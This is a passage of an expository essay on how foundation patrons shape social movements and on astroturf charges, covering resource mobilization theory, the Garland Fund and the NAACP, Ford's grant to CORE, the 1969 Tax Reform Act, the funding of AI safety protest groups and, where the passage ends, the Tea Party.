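# Foundation funding of social movements and the astroturf problem for AI safety activism

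## How patrons affect movements, and what counts as astroturf

Foundations, and often companies or wealthy individuals, pay part of the costs of groups that campaign for social or political change. An outsider who pays a substantial share is the group's patron. The money buys organizers, offices, travel and publicity. It can also change what a group asks for, and it gives opponents a reason to call the group astroturf, a campaign that hides its sponsor and poses as the spontaneous action of ordinary people. In 2025 and 2026, critics made that charge against several groups that campaign for AI safety, meaning protection against the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence.

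In a hypothetical case, sixty volunteers in a group called Clear River want a chemical plant in their town to close. They protest at its gates once a month, and the group runs on $40,000 a year in small donations. A foundation offers them $200,000, five times their budget, to hire a director and rent an office. With that money they could protest every week, and in the state capital too. But they would have to raise money for salaries the next year, they would be reluctant to annoy the foundation, and the plant manager could tell the local paper that an out-of-town foundation was behind the campaign. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s over whether movements should take such money, and on what terms.

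### Resource mobilization and the case against it

Sociologists had long explained movements by grievances. In *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, McCarthy and Zald (1973) called this the classical model, in which people who share a hardship find one another, leaders emerge from among them, and the members supply the money and labor. McCarthy and Zald thought few recent American organizations fit this model. Many had full-time leaders, money from outside the aggrieved group, and members who existed mainly on paper. In their alternative, resource mobilization theory, discontent is plentiful but resources are scarce, so the supply of money, staff, free time and press attention determines whether a movement grows.

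In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) addressed a problem that the economist Mancur Olson raised in 1965. If a campaign closes a polluting plant, everyone in town gets clean water, including the people who stayed at home, so each resident has little reason to campaign. Part of their answer was that some supporters, whom they called conscience constituents, give time or money to causes that won't benefit them directly. They proposed that the more money these supporters have, the more movement organizations will form, no matter how poor the people those organizations work for.

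McCarthy and Zald drew their evidence from grants listed in the periodical *Foundation News*. Grants for what they called social participation rose from $3.7 million in 1962, or 1.1 percent of the total, to $54.9 million in 1969, or 8.1 percent. Recipients ranged from neighborhood groups working on open-housing laws to the Sierra Club and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). The list left out grants under $10,000, and McCarthy and Zald admitted that they could not isolate the share that reached movement organizations. The figures also don't establish whether the funding or the protest came first. In the civil rights movement, protest generally preceded outside funding. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, argued that a group's own organization is the main factor in whether and how it mobilizes.

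Piven and Cloward (1977), in *Poor People's Movements*, were much more hostile to the kind of organization that patrons like to support. They studied four American movements: the unemployed workers' and industrial workers' movements of the 1930s, the southern civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement of the 1960s, in which they had taken part. They argue that poor people have little influence through elections, so officials give way only to disruption such as strikes, rent refusals and riots. During such unrest, organizers try to build a permanent organization with a mass membership, believing that it will make the gains last. When workers erupted in strikes, Piven and Cloward write, "organizers collected dues cards." But members stay only while the organization keeps delivering something, and it cannot keep extracting concessions once the unrest ends. The organizers therefore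 turn to elites, who support them because an organization is less threatening than a crowd, especially if it depends on elite support. After the unrest, these patrons lose interest, and the organization either folds or survives by becoming useful to them.

Reviewers objected to Piven and Cloward's argument. The historian Eric Hobsbawm replied that the poor need not just a means of pressure but also organizations that can carry out policies, and Piven and Cloward themselves granted that the industrial unions had lasted and kept protecting workers. The debate ran through the 1980s. According to *Organizational Issues*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the outcome was that the taming effect is real but organizations sometimes help groups win, depending on the movement and its circumstances.

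The two sides disagree partly because they measured different things. McCarthy and Zald counted organizations, staff and grants, while Piven and Cloward looked at concessions won. If a foundation doubled the number of anti-pollution groups in a state but left factory owners less worried than before, both accounts would be right. Piven and Cloward's argument also depends on the poor having no source of influence except disruption. It probably applies less to Clear River if the sixty volunteers include two lawyers and a chemist, who can use money for lawsuits and testimony without the group giving up its protest at the gate.

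### Selection, adaptation and professionalization

Channeling occurs when patrons' choices about which groups and activities to fund steer a movement toward moderate goals and tactics. It can happen in more than one way, and the differences affect how to tell whether it has happened.

Patrons can change a movement through selection even if no group in it changes. When they give to moderate groups and pass over militant ones, the moderate groups grow. McCarthy and Zald cite a 1970 study by Jules Cohen of 247 of America's largest companies, 201 of which had some program of social action. A quarter of the companies had added the NAACP, the Urban League or the United Negro College Fund to their donation lists since 1967. Only three had begun giving to the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee or the National Welfare Rights Organization, which businessmen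 considered more militant. One San Francisco executive wanted to give to neighborhoods to "avoid the kind of demonstrations that have hurt a few competitors." Researchers can detect selection only by comparing groups, because any single group's history may show no change. A donor who prefers confrontation can also select for confrontational groups.

Adaptation happens inside a group, when its leaders change their demands or tactics to win or keep a grant. McCarthy and Zald expected the definition of grievances to "expand to meet the funds and support personnel available," as leaders learned to describe problems in terms that foundations would fund. They saw donors' influence in how civil rights groups responded to charges of anti-Semitism. The NAACP and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which both relied on Jewish donors, acted to protect those ties, while CORE was more willing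 to appeal to its mass base.

Movement capture occurs when a funder's money changes the priorities of a group that already had its own. It is hard to prove because the foundation doesn't have to give any instructions. Clear River's new director may leave the word "close" out of the grant application, and a year later the volunteers are campaigning for better filters. A shift that follows a grant may also have another cause, such as people changing their minds for good reasons.

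Professionalization, the replacement of volunteers by paid staff who make careers in movement organizations, can moderate a group even if the patron has no views on tactics. A director who has to meet a payroll has more reason to avoid a blockade than a volunteer does. Outside money also lets leaders do without members, because they can hire people to do the work members used to do for free. Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 study of American pro-choice groups, as summarized in University of Wisconsin–Madison slides, found that professional staff steadied their organizations in unfavorable years and made coalitions easier, but also moved the groups toward more institutional tactics. Corrigall-Brown warns in a later review that funders can push movements toward "less contentious actions and more bureaucratized forms" (abstract in *Soc 924*, a graduate reading list from the same university). Salaries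 alone are weak evidence of motive, though. Lawyers at one of Ralph Nader's consumer organizations earned $4,500 a year in the early 1970s, which McCarthy and Zald called a subsistence wage.

### The origin and meaning of "astroturf"

The accusation that a movement is manufactured predates the term "astroturf." In 1973 McCarthy and Zald noted that conservatives liked to attribute radical movements to outside agitators and outside money, which they claimed together created the appearance of widespread grievances. McCarthy and Zald rejected much of this analysis but found in it "more than a kernel of validity."

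The term "astroturf" goes back to a 1985 remark by Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas, about a flood of letters to his office. He said a fellow from Texas could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and "this is generated mail." *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) repeats a version in which the letters opposed a higher tax on alcohol, but does not vouch for the story. It also notes that the story leaves open whether the liquor lobby wrote and mailed the letters itself or drafted letters that real citizens then signed and mailed.

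The sociologist Edward Walker, who studies firms that organize public campaigns for business clients, defined the term more exactly. As Alloing and colleagues paraphrase his 2014 work, astroturfing consists of communication strategies that hide who sponsors a mobilization while claiming that it originates with the public. This definition requires both concealment and a false account of where the campaign came from, but it does not require payment. The firms Walker studies became a fixture of American politics in the 1970s. They use direct mail and telephone calls to get people to take part in politics on a client's behalf, and some of the people who respond no doubt mean what they write.

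A group can therefore have a patron without being fake. The National Council of Senior Citizens campaigned in the early 1960s for public health insurance for the elderly. Its main funder was the AFL-CIO, the federation of American unions, and it gathered its members only after a bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had declared that old people were not complaining. By the end of 1961 the council claimed 400,000 elderly members. The unions supplied the organization, so the campaign was in a sense manufactured, but as McCarthy and Zald remark, the elderly no doubt did need money for medical care.

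Alloing and colleagues distinguish sincerity, which is whether the sponsor is open about its role, from authenticity, which is whether the public in the campaign is real. A union that openly pays for pensioners' buses meets both standards. A company that puts its own name on a rally but hires the crowd is sincere, but its public is inauthentic. The hardest case is a real group with a secret patron. Some scholars count companies' or political groups' unreported funding of citizens' movements as astroturfing, while others reserve the word for front groups with no real supporters. Under Walker's definition, the answer depends on what the group says about its origins, and not mentioning a donor is a lesser fault than claiming to have none.

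### Four tests

A group can be open about its money and consist of real believers, but still have lost control of its program to a patron. Tests of sincerity and authenticity therefore miss some of the ways a patron can affect a group. We can distinguish the possible faults by asking four questions.

1. Does the group hide its sponsor? Naming the patron on request is better than nothing, and naming it unasked, with the amount, is better still.
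2. Do the participants hold the view without pay? A wage does not disprove belief. What matters is whether they held the view before the money came and would keep it if the money stopped.
3. Who sets the goals? Common Cause, an American reform lobby, had 108,000 members in the early 1970s, each paying $15 in dues. According to McCarthy and Zald they had no serious say in policy except by ceasing to pay, and the professional staff largely chose the positions.
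4. Does the group state its number of supporters truthfully? Huey Long, the Louisiana politician, claimed between four and seven million members for his Share Our Wealth Society in 1935. Joining cost nothing, so the figure said little about how many people would act.

Suppose Clear River accepts the $200,000. A year later, its website lists the foundation's name and the size of the gift. The sixty volunteers still come to the gate unpaid, along with three paid staff, a director and two organizers. The grant agreement covers water testing and talks with the plant's owners. The leaflets no longer include the demand for closure, although the members never voted to drop it. A press release refers to "9,000 members," which is the number of people who once signed an online petition.

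Clear River has no disclosure problem. Its participants are also genuine, since the volunteers wanted the plant gone before any foundation had heard of them, and the three salaries don't change that. But the terms of the grant determined what the group now asks for, which is movement capture. Its membership figure is also false. The volunteer who complains that the foundation has taken over is therefore right, but the plant manager is wrong to call Clear River astroturf.

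If the foundation instead asked for secrecy, and the director told reporters that the group lived on small donations, the manager would have a case, even though the same sixty people were standing at the same gate. The lie would also be risky, because people who learn they have encountered astroturfing lose trust in the organization behind it.

### The AI safety groups, their funders and their legal forms

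Until a few years ago, people worried about advanced AI worked mostly as insiders, in AI companies, government offices and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how some of them have since turned to public protest. Transformer is a news publication with a stake in the subject, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, and one of its publisher's funders, the Future of Life Institute, are both patrons in this field. The details below about PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI come from Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025).

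- PauseAI is a network of local organizations that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023. It calls for a temporary pause in the training of the most powerful general AI systems and holds small, lawful protests outside AI companies' offices.
- Stop AI dates from 2024. By PauseAI's account, its founders left because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and police arrested three of them there in February 2025.
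- ControlAI started in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup, which makes it an incubated group: one that an existing organization founds, staffs or first finances and that later separates from it. It buys advertising and lobbies legislators, and it does not organize demonstrations.
- Encode began in 2020 as a youth organization and campaigns for laws on AI.
- Humans First is a newer movement, which an AI safety organization started.

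Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that provides much of the funding for AI safety. Transformer calls Coefficient Giving the main funder of AI safety, but this does not mean it funds any particular protest group. ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its published strategy to criticizing it. The Future of Life Institute both makes grants and campaigns in its own name, and its open letter of March 2023 inspired PauseAI's central demand. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Employees of AI companies also give privately, and some of them fund opposition to their own employers.

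American groups and their backers can choose among several legal forms, which differ in the activities they allow and in what outsiders can learn about donors.

| Form | Tax-deductible gifts | Lobbying | Elections | Public list of donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) nonprofit | Yes | Limited | No support for or opposition to candidates | Generally no |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | No | Unlimited | Some, but not as its main activity | Generally no |
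| Super PAC | No | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, independent of candidates | Yes |

Organizers often run a 501(c)(3) for education and research alongside a 501(c)(4) for lobbying. Neither has to publish its donors, so a group can legally hide its sponsor. Some gifts still become public because private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, though often a year or more later. Super PACs must disclose their donors. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, an AI industry network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. But when a 501(c)(4) donates to a super PAC, the disclosure lists only that organization, not its donors.

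## Foundation money in the civil rights movement, 1922 to 1980

The idea of movement capture comes from a study of one grant. In 1930 a small left-wing foundation in New York promised the NAACP $100,000 for lawsuits against racial segregation. The campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision that states may not segregate public schools, and earlier historians praised the foundation for it. *The Price of Civil Rights*, a 2019 study by the political scientist Megan Ming Francis, argues instead that the foundation exploited the NAACP's poverty to move it away from its main cause, the fight against lynching and mob violence.

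### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

In 1920 Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate who blamed private property for most human unhappiness, refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), persuaded him to accept the money and let a board of radicals and reformers give it away. Baldwin set up the American Fund for Public Service, better known as the Garland Fund, in 1922. *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt 2022) puts the fund's resources at nearly $2 million by the end of the decade. The Rockefeller foundations, by comparison, had already given away $575 million. The fund's dozen or so directors included socialists, union organizers, liberal lawyers and a few Communists. One of them, James Weldon Johnson, also ran the NAACP.

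Garland asked the directors not to use conditions, promises or any other means to control the groups they funded. For several years the directors mostly responded to applications. In the first round they received 320 and approved 49, including one from the NAACP to publicize an anti-lynching bill in Congress. The House passed the bill by a two-thirds majority, but it died in the Senate. In 1923 the NAACP won *Moore v. Dempsey*, a case about twelve Black men sentenced to death in Arkansas. The Supreme Court held that a trial dominated by a mob is not a fair trial.

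In May 1929 the directors changed how they chose projects. Morris Ernst, a lawyer and the fund's treasurer, complained that there was "little of genius in any of our plans" and proposed that committees of directors design projects themselves. The board agreed to stop taking applications and to consider only projects that a director or a committee sponsored. Johnson, Ernst and the magazine editor Lewis Gannett formed the Committee on Negro Work. That October they asked the board for about $300,000 so that the NAACP could campaign for equal rights in schools, voting booths, railroad cars and juries. The smallest item in their budget was $10,000 for work against lynching.

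Other directors disliked the cost, the reliance on lawsuits and the weak connection to labor. In 1930 the board approved a smaller plan by six votes to five. It paid only for lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing, and no longer covered lynching. Then the Depression destroyed much of the fund's portfolio, and the directors told the NAACP in 1931 that they could not keep their promise.

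| Year | Purpose | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922–23 | Publicity for the anti-lynching bill | $3,365.50 | Granted |
| 1926 | Study of southern school spending by W. E. B. Du Bois, editor of the NAACP's magazine | $5,000 | Granted |
| 1929 | Campaign for equal rights in several fields, with $10,000 for lynching | $294,000–314,000 | Proposed only |
| 1930 | Lawsuits in four fields | $100,000 | Pledged |
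| 1933 | Lawsuits on schools and transportation | $20,000 | Half approved, the rest left for later |

In the end, according to Witt, the NAACP received "barely $30,000" of the $100,000. Charles Hamilton Houston, the lawyer who took over the campaign in 1934, decided that $10,000 could not support national programs on both schools and transportation, so he concentrated on schools.

### Francis's evidence

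To show that the fund changed the NAACP's priorities, Francis had to establish what they were beforehand. She coded the subjects in the minutes of its board meetings from 1911 to 1940. In every year from 1911 to 1931, the board gave more attention to racial violence than to labor, education or voting. Attention to education rose sharply after 1931. Francis also cites a 1924 report for the fund in which Johnson made five recommendations. He put publicity against lynching first and a legal defense fund that could build on *Moore* second, followed by help for Black industrial workers and farmers and, last, a fair share of public school money.

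Her other main evidence is a set of letters from early 1930, when the committee was cutting its proposal to $100,000. Some directors wanted to know what the NAACP was doing about labor, so Johnson asked his colleague Walter White for a list. White put the work against racial violence first, added a study of lynching, and did not mention education. On March 8 Ernst scolded White for being slow with cost estimates, and White asked Johnson for advice. Johnson guessed that Ernst wanted plans for "the legalistic ones," but told White that "you ought to make ours." White then wrote to Ernst that if Ernst would say specifically what he wanted, "I will give you what you want." Two weeks later White sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested" and said he had "no pride of authorship."

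Francis believes White wrote his memorandum to order and that his delays were a quiet form of resistance. Historians had cited the memorandum as proof that the NAACP itself chose education. She notes that the fund held three of the five seats on the joint committee that oversaw the grant. Du Bois complained in 1930 that the fund had deliberately excluded his magazine. He had argued in 1918 that white foundations found it easier to work for Black people than with them, and by Francis's account he preferred grants that let recipients run the work.

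The letters are good evidence that a donor's representative shaped the plan. They are weaker evidence about lynching, because nobody in the passages Francis quotes weighs lynching against education. White's complaint to Ernst was that Ernst had been vague. "Legalistic" could describe any lawsuit, including the kind Johnson had asked for in 1924. Many fundraisers tell donors they have no pride of authorship even when they are happy with a project.

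The rule change of May 1929 supports her argument better. After it, the NAACP could no longer take a request for money to fight lynching straight to the board. A committee of the fund had to want the project first. But Johnson sat on that committee, so it is difficult to separate the fund's choices from the NAACP's. Francis thinks he had to be cautious as the only Black director. Still, the decision to begin with school funding appears in a program synopsis of June 1930 that her own notes attribute to Johnson. Houston took the last step, from two subjects to one, because the money had shrunk.

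The NAACP kept lobbying Congress against lynching, and Francis does not claim that it gave up the issue. But it had earlier worked on the White House and the courts as well, and most of its resources were now committed to the school cases. Francis does not accuse the directors of bad faith. In her account, capture requires only that a funder has its own priorities and that the recipient has no other funder to turn to. The NAACP was in that position. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported it, and no donor had given it as much as $1,000.

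### Accounts kinder to the fund

Witt, whose history of the fund, *The Radical Fund*, appeared in 2025, has argued with Francis in print. In their first exchange, which the legal historian Dan Ernst (2020) introduced in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, Witt contended that the NAACP's leaders had subtly co-opted the fund and turned its money toward an agenda they already had. He has since changed his position. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, a defense of his book, Witt (2025) describes the relationship as "mutual remaking" rather than capture or co-optation, in which Black organizations learned from the industrial unions how to organize and the unions learned how much the racism of white workers stood in their way.

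"Mutual remaking" is an incomplete answer to Francis. The two sides may well have learned from each other, but one of them could still have decided in 1930 what the NAACP would sue over. Witt's account of the board's vote bears on her argument more directly. Communist directors and their allies, including Baldwin, opposed the grant because they wanted to support groups that favored self-determination for the Black Belt, the majority-Black counties of the South. Social democrats and liberals outvoted them six to five. If the fund captured the NAACP, it did so with the vote of the NAACP's own leader and against five directors who did not want to pay for its lawsuits at all. Garland, whose money it was, later objected that the gifts to the NAACP were not radical enough.

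*The Radical Fund* also differs from Francis's article on who argued for the campaign. *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (Adams 2025), a favorable review by a law professor, quotes a passage in which Johnson and White tell the directors that grants to labor organizations have done little for Black workers because "the Negro does not dare organize today." They argue that lawsuits would help by creating "a psychological atmosphere favorable to bold, aggressive action." White is advocating his own theory in this passage, whereas Francis's article portrays him as reluctantly going along with the campaign.

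The documents may not settle this, because leaders learn to write what funders want to read, as McCarthy and Zald expected. The directors cared about labor, so White would have written much the same application about labor whether or not he believed in the lawsuits. His private letters to Johnson are better evidence than anything either man sent to the fund, and they support Francis on who was giving instructions.

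Witt (2025) also argues, in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, that the lawsuits were part of a strategy to change the class structure of the South. Better schools and legal protection from violence would make it possible for Black workers to organize, and equal school spending would bring state tax money into Black communities. On this view, the NAACP had not given up its work against violence for a gentler subject. An earlier draft of the book (Witt, 2020) suggests another reason for the change in strategy. By 1922 Johnson had put enormous effort into the anti-lynching bill and lost, and Witt writes that this led him, at least for a while, to stop campaigning for votes in Congress and work on public opinion instead. If so, the NAACP's strategy was already changing before Ernst wrote to anyone.

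The fund's critics disagree about what the education campaign displaced. The legal historian Risa Goluboff (2025), in *Putting labor, civil rights, and civil liberties at the center of the American story*, recalls that her earlier book used the campaign's founding plan, which Nathan Margold wrote with the fund's money, largely as evidence that the NAACP had little interest in Black workers. She now calls her treatment of the fund "fleeting and piecemeal." Francis argues that the campaign displaced protection from violence. Both could be right, since a poor organization that takes up one large project has to neglect several others.

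### What would have happened without the grant

Francis herself believes that without the fund there would have been no *Brown*. According to Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), which praises her article, we cannot know whether the movement would have gotten further by keeping its original focus. But we can narrow the question by estimating whether the NAACP would have sued over schools anyway and what it could have achieved against lynching.

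The payments seem too small to explain the NAACP's long commitment to school cases. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) warns that it would be easy to overstate the effect of one small foundation, and $30,000 could not have paid for a quarter-century of litigation. The money paid for Margold's plan and Houston's early work, and the NAACP and its legal arm then carried on with their own resources until 1954. If the grant had been the only thing keeping the NAACP focused on education, we would expect it to have returned to its old priorities when the grant ran out, but it did not. Its leaders may have wanted to bring the school cases all along. Alternatively, a small early grant could have had a large effect that outlasted the donor because it came when the NAACP was building a legal department, so the first lawyers learned school law, won some cases, and trained their successors to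 bring more.

A bigger lobbying budget would probably not have been enough to win a federal law against lynching. The NAACP already had a majority in the House in 1922, but southern Democrats could stop a bill in the Senate, and Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022. The courts were more promising. *Moore* was a recent victory, but the legal defense fund that the NAACP tried to build on it held only $1,068 in 1924. The most plausible loss is therefore a longer series of cases about mob trials and forced confessions, which Johnson had put second on his list. Nobody can say whether those cases would have been worth more than *Brown*.

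### Protest and funding in the 1950s to 1970s

By the late 1960s the civil rights movement had dozens of organizations and many more donors, so one grant can't show how patrons affected the movement as a whole. Sociologists tried to measure that effect statistically, and slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison summarize the two best-known attempts.

Jenkins and Eckert (1986) compared newspaper reports of protests and other movement events with data on funding. They tested whether outside money and professional organizations had started the movement, as McCarthy and Zald's theory suggested, and whether the money later tamed it. They found that the movement began when Black communities mobilized, and that outside funding followed. That funding declined after 1973, once disruption had died down.

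The evidence on whether foundation money tamed the movement was mixed. Funders favored moderate organizations, increasingly so after the mid-1960s, and Jenkins and Eckert concluded that this channeled movement organizations in a moderate direction. But some grants went to groups that the donors knew to be militant, and these looked like real support rather than attempts to buy the groups off. The money also didn't seem to distract the movement from the more militant agenda of Black Power, which called for Black political and economic control of Black communities. These findings are compatible, because patrons can decide which organizations have offices and staff without controlling what protesters demand.

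Herbert Haines (1984) studied how militants affected the income of moderates. A movement's radicals can reduce support for its moderates by causing a backlash that hurts everyone, or increase it by frightening people in power into dealing with the moderates. These are called negative and positive radical flank effects. Malcolm X described the positive kind in Selma, Alabama, in 1965, during Martin Luther King's campaign there. He said that if white people saw what the alternative was, "perhaps they'll be more willing to hear Dr. King."

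Haines followed the income of seven organizations. The National Urban League, the NAACP, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF) and the Southern Regional Council were the more established ones. King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), CORE and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) relied more on direct action. Between 1950 and 1970, as the movement became more radical, funding rose both for the movement as a whole and for the moderates. Haines inferred that militancy had increased this funding, since a financial backlash against militancy should have reduced the moderates' income.

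The growth was very uneven. The Wisconsin slides chart the seven organizations' incomes from 1952 to 1970 on a scale that reaches $16 million a year, but a scale of $3.5 million is enough without the Urban League. The total for "the movement" therefore depends heavily on the League, which in the 1960s worked mainly on job training, education and housing. Part of the League's growth may reflect demand for those services.

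Other changes could also explain the increase. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 created a great deal of legal and administrative work, and donors who had avoided a protest movement might have been glad to help enforce a law. Foundations grew richer, and some changed their leaders. Television showed peaceful marchers being beaten, and sympathy for them could have moved donors more than fear of riots did. These changes coincided with rising militancy, and about twenty annual figures for one movement are too few to separate their effects. The decline after 1973 also has more than one possible cause. Donors may have lost interest because the threat had passed, as Piven and Cloward would predict, but the stock market also fell by almost half in 1973 and 1974, which shrank foundation endowments.

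Haines's categories are also a problem because the groups in them changed. CORE and SNCC were interracial and committed to nonviolence in 1960 but advocated Black Power by 1967, so the radical flank was different at the start and end of the series. Even if Haines is right, he has shown that radicals helped moderates raise money, not that they helped the movement reach its goals. Later researchers have tested radical flank effects with surveys and experiments, including on climate protest.

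### The Ford Foundation and CORE

The files of the Ford Foundation, then by far the largest in the world, provide better evidence of motive than time series do. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Big Philanthropy and Social Justice*, which draws on those files, reports that grants relating to Black Americans rose from 2.5 percent of Ford's domestic program spending in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970.

The increase began with Christopher Edley, Ford's first Black program officer, who surveyed the civil rights field in 1965. He argued that the foundation had done little about race and should help put the new Civil Rights Act into practice. His argument supports the view that legislation, rather than fear of militants, attracted the money. But Edley also visited SCLC, CORE and SNCC, concluded that none of them could lead the movement, and said the foundation could help "reduce the dominant role of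 the man in the street." He may have been tailoring his argument to Ford's president, Henry Heald, who was so cautious about race that the staff thought the subject taboo. After riots peaked in 1967, staff tried to strengthen the movement's moderates against its extremes, much as Haines would expect.

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, replaced Heald as Ford's president in 1966 and declared racial equality the country's most urgent domestic concern. Most of the money went to established groups. In 1966 the Urban League received $600,000 for a headquarters building and $1.5 million for housing projects, and by 1970 Ford was giving it just over $4 million a year. The LDF received $1 million for a legal aid program for the poor and later $1.15 million for general support. SCLC received one program grant, of $230,000, for training ministers, and SNCC received nothing.

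The Ford Foundation's staff judged groups partly by how well they ran meetings. Bryant George, a program officer and civil rights leader, observed the SCLC training conference in Miami in February 1968 and reported "extraordinarily poor planning" and too much rhetoric. In a separate three-page memorandum, he assured his superiors that a planned march on Washington was not on the agenda. A foundation with such standards will favor groups that hire administrators, whatever it thinks of their demands. In *Black Organizations and White Money*, the journalist Glen Ford (1975) complained that the availability of white money had led Black organizations to "restructure themselves into fund-raising agencies."

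CORE was a deliberate exception to the preference for moderates. According to a 1967 strategy paper, the staff wanted to help CORE and SCLC in "fashioning rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action." That year Ford gave $475,000 to CORE's Cleveland chapter, partly for a voter registration drive in the city's Black neighborhoods. *The New York Times* reported the grant on its front page in July and predicted resentment, noting that the drive might increase the vote for Carl Stokes, a Black candidate for mayor. Stokes won a few months later, becoming the first Black mayor of a major American city.

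Scholars have disagreed about how Ford affected CORE. Robert Allen argued in 1969 that the foundation tamed it, shifting it from Black Power to Black capitalism. The historian Karen Ferguson, in *Top Down* (2013), also thinks that liberal elites wanted to "domesticate black power." But according to *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle*, by Kohl-Arenas and Francis, she found that Ford and CORE already shared a moderate idea of Black Power, rather than a radical group selling out. In this idea, Black communities would organize, develop leaders and move up within the existing economy. Ford funded it and left out versions that rejected individual advancement and called for separate Black institutions.

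Ferguson's reading fits selection better than capture, because the grant gave one current in Black politics a budget its rivals lacked, and the people who lost influence were mostly outside CORE.

Kohl-Arenas and Francis describe a clearer case of a patron's terms changing a program. In 1968 Ford helped Cesar Chavez, who led a strike and boycott by California farmworkers, set up a nonprofit service center. Chavez had originally opposed outside funding. After years of hard negotiation with Ford and another foundation, he accepted terms that ruled out pressure in the "economic sphere," meaning against the growers. Both are critics of foundations, but a written restriction is much easier to verify than the pressure Francis infers from White's letters.

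### The Tax Reform Act of 1969

The Ford Foundation's staff saw the Cleveland grant as a way to steer a militant group toward legal and democratic methods. Many white conservatives thought a New York foundation was stirring up unrest and had bought an election. Opponents had already threatened to boycott Ford cars, and dealers were furious, although the company and the foundation were independent. The foundation had not hidden the grant, CORE's members were real, and the voters who registered were entitled to vote. None of this protected the foundation, because its critics objected to the money itself and to what it helped Black voters do.

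Politicians had attacked funders of Black and radical causes before. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2025) notes that state and federal officials had targeted the Garland Fund for its radical associations, and the fund spent years fighting the tax authorities over its exemption. Congress had also investigated foundations in the early 1950s, and Representative Wright Patman had been investigating them since 1961. When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, he encouraged scrutiny of liberal foundations, and within a month the House began hearings. Bundy had to testify, and according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, his staff had prepared notes on nineteen controversial grants. The CORE grant was one of the main subjects of questioning. Bundy later said he had believed CORE was responsible and careful, but not sophisticated enough to foresee the political consequences.

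Congress passed the Tax Reform Act that December. It put private foundations under stricter rules than other charities:

- Foundations pay penalty taxes if they spend money on lobbying or on influencing an election.
- They may fund voter registration only through a nonpartisan group that works in at least five states and in more than one election period. No single foundation may supply more than a quarter of that group's support.
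- They must watch and report on how the money is spent when they give to an organization that is not a public charity.
- They must pay out a minimum amount every year, pay a tax on their investment income (4 percent at first), and avoid financial dealings with their own donors and managers.

The voter registration rule looks like retaliation for Cleveland. A drive in one city, in the year of one mayoral election, with most of its money from one foundation, would violate the rule in three ways. Retaliation is a weaker explanation for the rest of the Act. Rich families had used foundations to avoid taxes and keep control of companies. Those abuses had interested Patman, and they would have given Congress reason to forbid self-dealing even if Ford had never funded CORE. The backlash over civil rights accounts for the registration rule almost entirely, and it probably made the Act stricter and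 easier to pass.

The retaliation also affected groups that had done nothing to provoke it. The Voter Education Project, a much larger registration effort in the South, had relied on a few foundations, mainly Taconic and Field. It covered enough states to qualify under the new law, but it could no longer take more than a quarter of its support from any one foundation.

Ford gave CORE and SCLC only one grant each, and its staff concluded that trying to moderate such groups was not worth the trouble. By 1970 they had chosen to concentrate on civil rights litigation, public interest law and minority businesses. By 1976 the foundation had put nearly $31 million into public interest law organizations. According to an internal evaluation that year, the litigation dollar "tends to buy more than the community development dollar." Ford had begun this work in 1967, so the Act can't have been the original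 cause, but it gave foundations a reason to prefer lawyers to organizers.

The legal scholar David Pozen argues that tax law since 1969 has pushed foundations toward litigation by giving it clearer tax advantages than other strategies. Witt doubts this. He says a movement that needs both lawsuits and organizing should do more of both when lawsuits get cheaper, just as a baker who gets cheaper flour makes more pies rather than putting extra flour in the crust. He allows an exception for movements whose members disagree about the right mix of strategies, because a tax advantage can then strengthen one faction against another. The Garland Fund's directors had that kind of disagreement when they split six to five over the NAACP's lawsuits.

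## The Tea Party: a sponsored movement with real members

In 2009 Democrats complained that conservative money was stirring up protest, much as conservatives had complained about the Ford Foundation's money in the late 1960s. The Tea Party, named after the 1773 protest in which Boston colonists threw taxed tea into the harbor, opposed President Barack Obama's spending plans and later his health care bill. National organizations with wealthy donors promoted it from its first weeks, but it also had local groups all over the country, which those organizations neither paid for nor controlled.

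### What the sponsors supplied

Within weeks of Obama taking office in January 2009, people were protesting against his economic stimulus and housing policies. The political scientist Vanessa Williamson told Catalyst (2017) that these first protests were scattered and often drew only a few dozen people. On February 19, Rick Santelli, a presenter on the business channel CNBC, complained on air that federal mortgage aid would "subsidize the losers" and called for another tea party. By the end of February, a coalition of conservative advocacy groups had organized coordinated protests. The same groups had tried and failed several times before to start a mass movement, according to *The Tea Party*, the opening chapter of a book by Patrick Rafail and John McCarthy (2023). McCarthy also developed resource mobilization theory with Zald.

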